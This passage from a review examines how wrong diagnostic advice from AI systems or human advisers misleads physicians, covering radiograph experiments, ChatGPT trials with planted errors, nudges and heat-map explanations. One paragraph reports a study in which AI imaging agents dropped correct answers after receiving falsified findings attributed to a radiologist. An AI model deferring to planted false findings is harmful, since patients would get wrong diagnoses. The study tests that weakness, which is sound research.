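If confident physicians reacted like the self-rated experts, selective prediction would make them more receptive to the predictions the software still shows. They would gain more from the good predictions but also lose more to errors the detector missed. The adviser in the finance experiment never gave bad advice, so Wolczynski and colleagues could not observe the effect of missed errors.

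### Physicians, advanced practice practitioners and earlier AI users

Wrong predictions seemed to mislead nurse practitioners and physician assistants much more than physicians. Physicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 64 to 58 percent, while the other clinicians' fell from 68 to 45 percent. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that these clinicians, who usually work under a physician's supervision, may be less confident in their own judgment or more used to accepting someone else's diagnosis.

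The 17-point difference between the two losses is very uncertain. Only 66 of the 259 clinicians were advanced practice practitioners, and about half of those saw the wrong predictions, so the 45 percent comes from roughly 120 ratings. In the first version the corresponding figure was 51 percent, with an interval from 35 to 67. The researchers called the comparison exploratory and did not test it for significance because the groups were too small.

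The practitioners' unaided accuracy on the 28 harder items is also surprisingly high. They did better than physicians on these items, although they did worse on the 107 easier ones, with 76 percent correct compared with 82 percent. Their lead on the harder items may be due to chance, which would exaggerate the drop that followed. If their true unaided accuracy on those items were 60 percent, the loss would be 15 points instead of 23. For treatment, the difference between the groups was already smaller in the first version, where practitioners lost 17 points and physicians lost nine.

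Sound predictions raised the practitioners' diagnostic accuracy by six points and the physicians' by five, although the practitioners had more room to improve. If the practitioners were generally more ready to agree with the software, that difference should have been larger. Less training may still make clinicians easier to mislead, but this study is only weak evidence of it.

About 30 percent of the clinicians had used AI before. Before seeing the predictions, both they and the other clinicians had a diagnostic accuracy of 80 percent on the 107 items. With the predictions, the experienced users reached 89 percent (interval 80 to 94) and the rest reached 84 percent (73 to 91), but these intervals overlap widely. If the difference is real, experienced users may simply trust software more, which would also expose them more to its errors, or they may have learned to recognise when to follow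 a prediction.

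## How did internists and emergency physicians respond to wrong advice on chest radiographs?

In a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, internists and emergency physicians reading chest radiographs accepted about six in ten of the wrong diagnoses suggested to them, and radiologists accepted about half. Labeling the advice as coming from an AI system or from a radiologist made no measurable difference to either group's accuracy. Accuracy was 38 percentage points higher with right advice than with wrong advice among the internists and emergency physicians, and 40 points higher among the radiologists. The study had no group without advice, so these gaps don't measure how much the wrong advice lowered accuracy.

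The hospital clinicians in the respiratory failure studies could weigh a doubtful score against laboratory results and a physical examination. In this experiment, physicians had only a radiograph and a short clinical history, so most of the evidence was in an image that only the radiologists had specialist training to read. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a later study with the same radiographs, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) point out that physicians without radiology training often have to read the images themselves during night and weekend shifts.

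### Human advice under an AI label

The participants were 80 internists, 47 emergency physicians and 138 radiologists from hospitals in the United States and Canada. Nearly three-quarters were under 35. The internists had practiced for an average of about four years, the emergency physicians for six and the radiologists for seven.

A panel of three radiologists picked candidate radiographs from a public database, and six other radiologists checked that the human-written advice, both right and wrong, was plausible. Each piece of advice consisted of written findings and a primary diagnosis. When the diagnosis was wrong, the researchers supplied plausible findings to support it, so physicians saw a coherent false report, which is probably harder to dismiss than a score from 0 to 100 alone.

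The researchers randomly assigned each physician one adviser for all the cases. They told some physicians that the advice came from CHEST-AI, a deep learning model, and the rest that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. They described both as performing on par with experts in the field, so the descriptions differed only in whether the adviser was a machine or a person. In every case, they mentioned the adviser again when asking physicians to rate how much they trusted that adviser.

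Every physician reviewed the same eight cases in random order, six with correct advice and two with incorrect advice. The researchers chose that ratio because they expected any system in real use to be right more often than wrong. They estimated that the survey would take 10 to 15 minutes, or less than two minutes per case, but physicians could enlarge each image and adjust its contrast.

### Six in ten wrong suggestions accepted

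For each case, physicians reported whether they agreed with the suggested diagnosis, and those who disagreed had to write an alternative. The researchers scored only the agreement, not the alternative. An answer counted as correct if the physician accepted a right diagnosis, with or without a slight modification, or rejected a wrong one. For example, if the patient had a collapsed lung and the suggestion was pneumonia, a physician who rejected pneumonia and diagnosed heart failure would be scored as correct. Accuracy with wrong advice is therefore the share of wrong suggestions that physicians rejected, and the share of correct diagnoses may have been lower.

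The results for individuals are enough to work out that share. Of the IM/EM physicians, 17.32 percent rejected both wrong suggestions and 41.73 percent accepted both. The remaining 40.95 percent must have rejected exactly one, so as a group they rejected

17.32 + 40.95/2 ≈ 37.8 percent

of the wrong suggestions. Among radiologists, 28.26 percent rejected both and 27.54 percent accepted both, and the same arithmetic gives 50.4 percent.

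Gaube and colleagues report that correct advice made IM/EM physicians perform "37.53% better" and radiologists "40.10% better". These figures could be percentage points or relative increases, but only percentage points fit the other results. Adding 40.10 points to 50.4 percent puts radiologists' 2021 accuracy with correct advice at about 90 percent, while a relative increase would put it at only 71 percent. The first figure is closer to the 2023 study's result, in which radiologists were 88 percent accurate on six of the same cases when correct advice was given under a human name and the image had no markings.

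The regression in the 2021 study supports the same reading. Its coefficients imply that right advice multiplied IM/EM physicians' odds of a correct answer by roughly four to seven, depending on the label. A rise in accuracy from 38 to 75 percent multiplies the odds by about five, while a relative increase of 37.53 percent, from 38 to 52 percent, would not double them.

| Result | IM/EM physicians | Radiologists |
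|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted (accuracy with right advice) | 75% | 90% |
| Wrong suggestions rejected (accuracy with wrong advice) | 38% | 50% |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 62% | 50% |
| Right-wrong gap | 37.5 points | 40.1 points |

The first three rows are calculations from the published shares and gaps.

The gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice was almost equal in the two groups, although radiologists did better with both kinds. This gap reflects how much physicians' accuracy depended on the quality of the advice. Acceptance rates are a better measure of how well they could tell good advice from bad. IM/EM physicians accepted right suggestions only 13 points more often than wrong ones, and the difference was about three times as large for radiologists. Physicians also rated each suggestion from 1 to 7 for agreement, usefulness, trust and willingness to consult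 the adviser again. Wrong advice lowered the average score by 1.00 point among radiologists and by 0.40 among IM/EM physicians.

A physician who accepted all eight suggestions would have scored 75 percent, because six were right. The IM/EM physicians averaged about 66 percent. Under this scoring, they lost more correct answers than they gained by rejecting advice, since they rejected about 1.5 of the six right suggestions and only 0.8 of the two wrong ones. The radiologists averaged about 80 percent, so they gained more than they lost. If acceptance rates stayed the same, IM/EM physicians would score higher than someone who accepted everything only if more than about 40 percent of the advice was wrong. For radiologists, the threshold would be about 16 percent.

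### The label changed ratings but not answers

The radiograph experiment was better suited than the JAMA trial's single consultation case to test whether physicians defer to machines in particular or to any advice, because it varied only how the adviser was labeled. The label did not significantly affect the accuracy of either IM/EM physicians or radiologists, nor did it significantly change the effect of wrong advice. Much of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a readiness to follow any advice that sounds expert.

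Gaube and colleagues suggest that physicians anchored on the proposed diagnosis, giving it too much weight because they saw it first, and then looked for features on the image that would confirm it. Physicians usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague, but in this experiment they had the advice from the start. The wording of the survey may also have encouraged acceptance, because physicians were asked whether they agreed with the suggested diagnosis.

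The study could have missed a moderate effect of the label, though, even one as large as the ten-point loss in the follow-up study of hospital clinicians. If the IM/EM physicians were split evenly between the two advisers, each group responded to wrong advice about 127 times. The groups' rejection rates would have had to differ by about 13 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) made a similar comparison in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, but tested AI agents (language models that can use software tools) instead of physicians. The most advanced of their four models abandoned a correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when a false finding was attributed to a radiologist, and in one of 13 when it came from a tool. The label may not have caused this difference, because the agent received the radiologist's finding as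 a message but had to request the tool's finding as data. In the 2021 study, physicians saw both kinds of advice in the same form.

Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on the seven-point scale when they thought it came from an AI. The difference among IM/EM physicians was smaller and could be due to chance. Despite their lower ratings, radiologists were not measurably less likely to be misled by the AI's errors. Perhaps half a point is too little to change a decision, or radiologists felt they ought to sound sceptical. Either way, a hospital that asked its radiologists how much they trust a diagnostic tool would learn little about how often the tool's mistakes would mislead them.

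The lower ratings did not recur in 2023, when 117 other IM/EM physicians and 106 radiologists received only correct advice. For correct advice on unmarked images, the average rating was 4.96 in 2021 and 5.28 in 2023 with the AI label, and 5.28 and 5.26 with the human label. The researchers infer that the two wrong suggestions in the earlier study damaged the reputation of CHEST-AI but not that of Dr. Johnson, which would fit other research in which people forgave a person's mistakes more readily than a machine's. The inference is plausible but weaker than a result from random assignment, because it rests on separate samples recruited two years apart, and the second averaged ten years of experience instead of six.

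The 2023 study also found a small effect in the other direction. IM/EM physicians accepted correct advice about four percentage points more often when it was labelled as coming from AI, and radiologists did so about three points more often. Neither difference was significant, but the label had a significant effect when the researchers analysed all the physicians together. The study included no wrong advice, so it cannot show whether the AI label would also have made errors more persuasive.

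### Were some physicians easier to mislead?

Gaube and colleagues call physicians who accepted both wrong suggestions susceptible and those who rejected both critical. Of the 127 internists and emergency physicians, 53 were susceptible and 22 were critical. Of the 138 radiologists, 38 were susceptible and 39 were critical. The researchers conclude that individuals varied widely and that some were consistently easy to mislead.

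Two wrong suggestions are very little evidence about any one physician, however. If every IM/EM physician had had the same 62 percent chance of accepting a wrong suggestion, about 39 percent would have accepted both and 14 percent would have rejected both. The actual shares were 42 and 17 percent. For radiologists, chance would have put about 25 percent in each category, and the study found 28 percent. Physicians may well differ in how easily they are misled, but chance alone would have produced most of the spread in these results.

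Physicians who rejected both wrong suggestions were not especially good at recognising right advice. Only five of the 127 IM/EM physicians answered all eight cases correctly, so at least 17 of the 22 who rejected both wrong suggestions also rejected a right one. At the average acceptance rate of 75 percent, about four of the 22 would be expected to accept all six right suggestions, close to the actual five. Among radiologists, 18 answered all eight cases correctly, so 21 of the 39 who rejected both wrong suggestions also rejected at least one right one.

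None of the traits the researchers tested, including years in practice, knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it, predicted which radiologists or IM/EM physicians were misled. Radiologists with more experience were more accurate overall, but the IM/EM physicians showed no such pattern. Each person received only two wrong suggestions, so a real effect could have been hard to detect.

Physicians in both groups were less confident when their final diagnosis was wrong. Some of those who accepted bad advice may therefore have had doubts about it. Gaube and colleagues suggest that software could help in such cases by clearly showing how uncertain its advice is, but their experiment did not test this.

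### Findings behind the heart and at the top of the lungs

Physicians were less accurate with wrong advice in all eight cases, and the difference was especially large in two. To diagnose those two correctly, they had to check behind the heart and at the apices, the tops of the lungs. The diagnoses in the set included a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes through the diaphragm into the chest, and a pneumothorax at the top of a lung.

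A radiograph flattens the chest into one image, so structures at different depths overlap. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of radiographs in emergency care, gives this overlap as one reason small pneumothoraces and rib fractures are hard to see. The heart's shadow can hide a hernia. The collarbone and upper ribs cross the apex of the lung, where the edge of a partly collapsed lung may be only a thin line. Physicians who don't know these blind spots may never enlarge the area or adjust the contrast, and so may have no evidence against a wrong suggestion that explains the symptoms another way.

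Emergency departments frequently miss a pneumothorax when the signs are subtle, and it can quickly progress to a dangerous tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air builds up pressure in the chest (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026, *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*).

The large gap on these two cases may reflect the benefit of right advice as well as the harm of wrong advice. Right advice is most useful for findings that physicians tend to overlook, because it tells them where to look. The advice made less difference in a third case, where accuracy was low with both kinds. The patient had a broken rib, and the researchers think that physicians may have mistaken overlapping ribs for a nodule, a small round spot in the lung. In a fourth case, accuracy was fairly high even with wrong advice.

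These comparisons are rough because only about 32 IM/EM physicians and 35 radiologists saw each radiograph with wrong advice. The accuracy for a single case and group could easily be off by 15 percentage points or more. The pattern across the two hard cases makes clinical sense, but eight radiographs are too few to establish which kinds of findings make physicians most vulnerable to wrong advice.

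### Why the gap cannot be divided into benefit and harm

Internists and emergency physicians diagnosed 75 percent of cases correctly when the advice was correct and 38 percent when it was wrong. If their accuracy without advice would have been 70 percent, wrong advice lowered it by 32 points and correct advice raised it by only five. If it would have been 45 percent, wrong advice lowered it by seven points and correct advice raised it by 30. The results fit both possibilities equally well, but a hospital would draw opposite conclusions from the two.

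Other evidence is consistent with a wide range of baselines for the IM/EM physicians. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance* cites a study in which emergency physicians detected between 20 and 64.9 percent of the radiographic abnormalities that senior radiologists identified, depending on the type of abnormality. Detecting abnormalities is different from choosing a diagnosis, but these figures make a low baseline plausible. If wrong advice lowered the IM/EM physicians' accuracy by ten points, as it did among the hospital clinicians, their baseline would be about 48 percent and right advice would have raised their accuracy by 27 points.

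The gap in accuracy between cases with correct advice and cases with wrong advice can be a misleading measure of harm. In the follow-up study of hospital clinicians by Jabbour and colleagues, accuracy was 33 points higher on items with mostly sound predictions than on items with mostly wrong ones. Comparison with a baseline showed that 6 of those points were benefit from the sound predictions, 10 were harm from the wrong ones, and 17 arose because the second set of items was harder. The radiograph experiment avoids this difference in difficulty because it randomly assigned which of the same eight cases came with wrong advice, but it still cannot separate benefit from harm.

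Radiologists can also make many errors without AI. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, their false-positive rate was 51.4 percent without AI and at least 80.5 percent when the AI wrongly reported an abnormality.

Adding a group without advice to the 2021 experiment would not fully solve the problem of measuring the harm from wrong advice, because that group would have to name the right diagnosis, which is harder than rejecting a wrong one. A physician who missed a pneumothorax and diagnosed heart failure would be scored as wrong when working alone but right after rejecting a suggestion of pneumonia. The calculated loss from wrong advice would then be too small and could even appear as a gain. A fair comparison would have to score the diagnoses physicians wrote when they disagreed with the advice, using the same standard for everyone.

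## Does wrong written advice from a language model have the same effect?

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, gives its advice as fluent text instead of a score. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, physicians who could consult ChatGPT scored about 14 percentage points lower when half of its recommendations contained planted errors than when none did. The losses of 10 and 11 points among American hospital clinicians were measured against baseline, whereas this difference is relative to physicians who received ChatGPT's unaltered advice. The group given planted errors also received unaltered advice in half of its cases, so the effect of a single wrong recommendation was probably about twice as large.

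### Planted errors in three of six cases

A group led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore University of Management Sciences, ran the trial between 20 June and 15 August 2025 and described it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published in NEJM AI in 2026. Forty-four physicians took part, in person or by video call, and had 75 minutes to diagnose the cases in six vignettes. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

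The researchers randomly split 44 physicians into two equal groups. One group could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant mistakes that trained doctors should be able to identify. The registration did not limit the trial to any specialty or to acute illness, so the trial's results apply less directly to emergency and hospital care than those of the respiratory failure studies.

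Physicians could also use ordinary reference sources and did not have to look at ChatGPT's recommendation. About 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. In the studies of respiratory failure and chest radiographs, the advice appeared on the screen whether or not physicians wanted it.

Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each came from. Both groups had diagnosed the same six vignettes, so harder cases cannot explain the difference in scores.

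| Outcome | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points | −19.7 to −8.3 |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points | −26.6 to −10.0 |

The adjusted differences are larger than the unadjusted ones, which are 11.6 and 14.4 points. The adjustment corrects for chance differences between the groups, and it implies that the physicians who saw errors would have done slightly better than the rest without them. A correction of this size is unsurprising with only 22 physicians in each group, but it means the exact figure of 14 depends partly on the statistical model.

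The intervals are also narrow for such a small trial. They are about as wide as they would be if the two groups had given 264 independent answers, although each physician gave six related ones. Adjusting for vignette difficulty can legitimately narrow an interval, so this may not be a mistake, but the true uncertainty could still be somewhat greater than the table shows.

### The top diagnosis dominates the score

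The trial's main outcome was the diagnostic reasoning score. For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with findings for and against each, then named the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Under the scoring in the registration, the most accurate top diagnosis earns 18 points, a reasonable alternative earns nine, and a wrong one earns none. Every other item earns at most one point. If the findings for each diagnosis and the findings against it were scored as separate items, the maximum was 30 points, and the top diagnosis made up 60 percent of that maximum.

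An earlier registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave very different weights. In it, the top diagnosis earned at most two points, about 9 percent of the total by the same calculation. MedPath's copy gives the new weights but still lists the trial as recruiting, which suggests that the researchers changed the weights before they had results.

The choice of weights affects how large the harm appears. If the top diagnosis counted for 60 percent of the combined score, the published averages imply that scores on everything else fell from about 77 to 69 percent, roughly half as much as the score for the top diagnosis. Under the earlier weights, the simple difference in the combined score would have been about eight points instead of 11.6. Wrong advice seems to have changed which diagnosis physicians chose more than it damaged the rest of their reasoning, but a physician who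 lists the right findings and picks the wrong disease may still treat the patient wrongly.

### What one wrong recommendation might cost

The reported scores average all six cases, although only three contained planted errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the whole difference arose in half of the cases:

14.0 × 6/3 = 28 points per case with wrong advice

The same calculation gives about 37 points for the top diagnosis. Without statistical adjustment, the estimates are 23 and 29 points.

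If everyone finished, each group gave 132 top diagnoses, and the scores correspond to about 12 wrong answers in the group without planted errors and 31 in the group with them. The 19 additional mistakes would all be among the 66 answers on cases with wrong advice, so the errors misled physicians in somewhat more than a quarter of those cases.

The assumption that the other three cases were unaffected may be wrong. A physician who catches ChatGPT in an error might start to ignore its good advice, which would lower accuracy in those cases too. If accuracy there fell by four points, the effect on cases with planted errors would be 24 points instead of 28. Catching an error could also make a physician more careful with every case. That would raise the estimated effect of wrong advice, but only slightly, because accuracy in the cases with good advice had little room to improve.

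Optional consultation lowers the estimate because wrong advice is unlikely to mislead physicians who never read it. If the 30 percent who did not consult ChatGPT were unaffected, a 28-point average would mean a difference of about 40 points among those who did. The 28-point figure may be more relevant to a hospital if its physicians can also choose when to consult the software. The 40-point figure better reflects how persuasive the text was, and it is close to the gap of about 38 points between correct and incorrect advice among the internists and emergency physicians who read chest radiographs.

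### Would physicians have done better without ChatGPT?

How much of those 28 points is a loss from baseline depends on how much ChatGPT's good advice helped, and other trials have had conflicting results on that. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, Qazi's group gave some of 58 AI-trained physicians access to GPT-4o and the others only conventional online resources. Those with GPT-4o scored 71 percent on average and the others 43 percent, according to LUMS. But Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found no significant gain from GPT-4 over conventional resources in a trial with family, internal and emergency medicine physicians.

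If good advice also raised scores by 28 points in the trial with planted errors, physicians working without ChatGPT would have scored about 57 percent. That matches the estimated score on cases with wrong advice, so the errors would have wiped out the benefit of ChatGPT without making physicians do worse than they would have alone. If good advice added nothing, physicians would have scored about 85 percent without ChatGPT, and wrong advice would have lowered their scores by the full 28 points.

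The ten-point loss among hospital clinicians falls within this range, which is too wide to show whether written advice does more or less harm than scores. Even the two trials from Lahore are hard to combine. Physicians with unaltered GPT-4o scored 71 percent in one and 85 percent in the other, so the cases or the scoring must have differed.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* provides some support for the idea that wrong advice can cancel a benefit. It reports that lists of possible diagnoses from a language model improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists, and that biased responses from the model greatly reduced the improvement.

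Researchers can measure the loss more directly by asking physicians for an answer before they see the advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with links to its sources and could change their own. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

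The published counts also make it possible to isolate the 92 of 736 decisions in which the model's answer was wrong. Physicians were right on 48 of those 92 before they saw the answer and on 31 afterwards, so the model's own mistakes lowered their accuracy by about 18 points, from 52 to 34 percent.

This loss is larger than the ten points in the respiratory failure studies, but it is based on 17 changed answers. Applying the published interval for how often physicians kept a right answer to these counts gives a possible loss of about 11 to 26 points. The dermatology physicians also had to commit to an answer first, which may have made them less likely to change their minds, and they answered exam questions outside acute care. No group answered twice without advice, though it seems unlikely that so many right answers would have turned wrong on a second look.

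Fluent text might mislead physicians more than a number because it sounds confident and can supply reasons. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested it directly. A direct test would give physicians the same wrong diagnosis for the same patients, randomly assigning some to see it as a score and others as a paragraph. Comparing separate trials cannot answer the question because their cases, physicians and scoring also differ.

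### Does AI training protect physicians?

Even after the 20-hour course, the physicians in Pakistan were influenced by errors that trained doctors should have been able to spot. Both groups had taken the course, so it is unknown whether it helped. Without it, the 14-point difference between them might have been larger, smaller or the same.

Training could reduce or increase the harm from wrong advice. Lessons on checking a model's output should help physicians notice mistakes, but lessons on writing good prompts may encourage them to use the software more often and expect more from it. A course could therefore increase the benefit of good advice without reducing the harm from bad advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that language models help more when physicians also receive AI training, but this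 concerns the benefit rather than the harm.

LUMS presents training as essential for safe use. The trial behind that recommendation trained all participants and varied only their access to GPT-4o, so it cannot show how much the training contributed. Scores were 71 percent with GPT-4o and 43 percent without it. In the American trial, GPT-4 brought no significant gain, but the difference between the two results may not be due to training, because the trials also took place in different countries and used different models.

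*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits before working with a chatbot. The students still did not reliably tell when the AI's influence was helpful and when it was harmful. But they had little clinical experience, and one lecture is much less than 20 hours of training. To measure whether training protects physicians from wrong advice, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take a course or not, then give all of them the same mix of right and wrong advice.

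### An accuracy rating and a traffic light

A warning beside the advice may be more useful than a course taken weeks earlier, because physicians see it when they have to decide. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. A behavioral nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves people free to choose. The researchers gave 72 physicians with AI training six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the vignettes contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

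One randomly chosen group saw only the recommendations. The other also received a two-part nudge. These physicians first saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical datasets, which was meant to give them realistic expectations. Each recommendation then came with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, with red for low confidence, according to Clinical Trials Finder, a site that republishes trial registrations. Each accuracy rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

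Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The nudge probably helped, but the benefit could be anything from trivial to large.

The 7.6-point gain is an average over cases with right and wrong advice. If the nudge affected only the three cases with errors, it raised scores on those by about 15 points. It could also have raised them by 20 points while lowering scores on the other cases by five, if physicians became too suspicious of good advice. Or part of the gain may have come from a green light persuading physicians to accept more good recommendations, rather than from resisting errors. A hospital would need separate results for right and wrong advice to know which of these effects to expect.

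The nudge trial had no group with error-free advice, so the harm in that trial is unknown. It also used a different version of ChatGPT from the earlier trial. Comparing the 15 points with the earlier trial's 28 therefore does not establish that the nudge reversed half of the harm.

Physicians saw both parts of the nudge together, so the trial cannot show which one worked. The traffic light seems the more likely cause, because it could distinguish one recommendation from another, while the general accuracy figure was the same for every case. That figure may even have encouraged too much trust, because a model that does well on standard datasets is right far more often than the altered recommendations in this trial, half of which contained errors.

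Planted errors may also be easier for other language models to detect than real ones. The researchers inserted them into ChatGPT's advice, so a second model that reads the case may reach the diagnosis ChatGPT would have given and rate the altered one as unlikely. If ChatGPT misdiagnoses a case on its own, the other three models may make the same mistake, and the physician would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis. The 7.6-point gain could therefore shrink in practice, much as hiding predictions would probably help less with a real error detector than it did with an oracle. A fairer test would use recommendations that ChatGPT got wrong without alteration.

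### When a wrong answer looks well supported

The dermatology study suggests how much harm a misleading sign of reliability could do. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians to judge whether the sources linked to each answer supported it, regardless of whether they thought the answer was correct. Among physicians who first answered correctly and then saw a wrong answer from the model, 23 of 25 kept their own answer when they thought no source supported the model's. When they thought at least one source did, only eight of 23 kept their own.

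Physicians who had first answered incorrectly also adopted the model's right answer more often when a source seemed to support it (77 percent of cases) than when none did (34 percent). Chanda and colleagues conclude that apparent support makes physicians more willing to accept both right and wrong advice.

The researchers did not randomly assign the support, so its effect may be smaller than these figures suggest. Physicians who were already inclined to believe the model's answer might have judged the same source more generously. The groups are also small, with 23 and 25 decisions, but a difference of 57 points is hard to attribute to chance, and the physicians had been explicitly asked to judge the sources they read.

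A physician who doubts a chatbot's advice can also ask it to reconsider, which wasn't possible with the fixed scores in the respiratory failure studies. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested such requests on 150 errors that AI systems had made while working through patient cases step by step. Telling a system only to reject its decision and reconsider resolved 24.8 percent of the errors, while explaining the problem and giving the correct action with the clinical reason resolved 73.6 percent.

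Physicians who see a red light but don't know the right diagnosis can make only the first kind of request, a simple rejection. These figures suggest that it would leave about three-quarters of the errors in place. However, a new potentially unsafe decision followed the more detailed correction in 30.2 percent of cases, compared with 19.7 percent after a simple rejection.

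## Did explanations reduce the harm?

Clinicians who can see what a prediction is based on might reject it when the basis is unsound. In the JAMA trial, Jabbour and colleagues tested this with heat maps, coloured overlays that mark the parts of a radiograph that most influenced the model. Biased models lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points when clinicians saw the maps and by 11.3 points when they saw only the scores, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations made physicians more accurate in several other experiments, but mainly because physicians accepted more of the right advice.

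The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees AI software used in healthcare. According to Malcom and Smith, guidance it had issued by December 2023 asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it. This review protects patients only if clinicians can recognise bad reasoning. If they cannot, someone has to find the bias before clinicians use the software, a step that Sarah Jabbour, the trial's first author, recommended in an interview with The Hospitalist.

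### What the heat maps showed

The researchers made the maps with a method called gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM. A neural network that reads images converts a radiograph into many coarse grids, each recording where a particular visual pattern appears. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the score for a disease would respond to a small change in each grid and uses the average response as that grid's weight. It then adds up the weighted grids:

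map = max(0, *w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*A*ₙ)

Here *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are the grids and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are their weights. Setting negative values to zero leaves only the regions that raised the score. Software then stretches the map to the size of the radiograph and colours it. The result is a blurred patch that shows only where the influential patterns were. A patch over the lower lung could mean that the model responded to an infection, to fluid or to a tube lying across the chest.

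Malcom and Smith show two examples from the trial. In a patient with pneumonia, the ordinary model's map highlighted part of the lung. In a patient without pneumonia, the biased model's map highlighted the collarbones, other chest bones and vertebrae. The researchers had trained this model to predict age and presented its output as a pneumonia score. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

The researchers meant these maps to look obviously wrong. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice the fault and stop relying on the predictions, and was surprised when they didn't.

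Clinicians in the heat map group saw a map only when the score was above 50, according to the copy of the trial's registration on Trials.co. The biased models always gave high scores to the patients covered by their rules, so these clinicians always had a map to check for those patients. Because low scores came without a map, the trial could not have shown whether explanations protect against false reassurance, such as a low heart failure score for a patient who has heart failure, even if the maps had worked.

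### A difference of 2.3 points

Clinicians who saw heat maps were slightly more accurate than those who saw only scores, with both the standard model and the biased ones. Each accuracy figure below is the 73.0 percent baseline plus or minus the reported change.

| Predictions | Scores only | Scores and heat maps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% | +1.5 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% | +2.3 points (rounded from unrounded data) |

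The 95 percent confidence interval for the 2.3-point difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points. The low end would mean that heat maps made the biased models somewhat more harmful, and the high end that they recovered nearly two-thirds of the lost accuracy. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations "did not mitigate this harmful effect", which is stronger than the result supports. The trial did not show that heat maps help, but it did not rule out a modest benefit.

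Biased models still did harm when clinicians could see the heat maps. The interval for the loss was 4.9 to 13.2 points, which excludes zero. The Hospitalist reports that the maps did little to improve specificity, where most of the loss had occurred.

By a rough calculation from the width of the interval, the trial would have needed about nine times as many clinicians, or more than 4,000, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a benefit as small as 2.3 points. Such a benefit might still have limited practical value, because it is only about a fifth of the loss. If the trial's accuracy figures average all three ratings in each case, and the maps affected only the rating with the biased score, the benefit on that rating would be about seven points and the loss about 34, so the share recovered would be the same.

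The 1.5-point difference with the standard model is also uncertain. Accuracy rose 4.4 points over baseline when physicians saw the maps (interval 2.0 to 6.9) and 2.9 points when they did not (0.5 to 5.2). These intervals overlap so much that the maps may have added nothing.

### Annotations on right and wrong advice

Gaube and colleagues (2023) found that marking the relevant area of a radiograph raised the accuracy of internists and emergency physicians by 5.66 percentage points. Radiologists gained 3.41 points, which could be due to chance. These figures exclude two of the eight cases: a normal radiograph with nothing to mark, and one that lacked its annotation because of a technical fault.

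All the advice in that study was correct, so a physician who accepted every suggestion without looking at the images would have had a perfect score. Anything that made physicians more likely to follow the advice would have raised their accuracy, whether or not it helped them judge the advice. The study therefore cannot show that annotations protect physicians from errors.

The annotations also seemed to help less when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI. The regression coefficients imply that the annotations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.3 when the advice was attributed to a radiologist and by about 1.3 when it was attributed to the AI. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance, but the smaller effect is more relevant to diagnostic software.

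A 2022 experiment reused the eight radiographs from the earlier study of right and wrong advice, and each physician again received six right suggestions and two wrong ones. The participants were 132 radiologists and 88 internists and emergency physicians in the United States, with a median of three years in practice. They were randomly assigned to see either boxes around the areas that supposedly supported the AI's diagnosis or a typical example of the suggested disease next to the patient's radiograph. Radiologists had prepared both kinds of explanation to imitate a working AI system.

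With wrong advice, physicians reached the correct diagnosis in 23.6 percent of cases when they saw boxes and 26.1 percent when they saw an example image. With right advice, the figures were 92.8 and 85.3 percent. The boxes had a clear advantage only when the advice was right. If the answers are treated as independent, the 2.5-point difference with wrong advice has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so one kind of explanation could still be moderately safer than the other.

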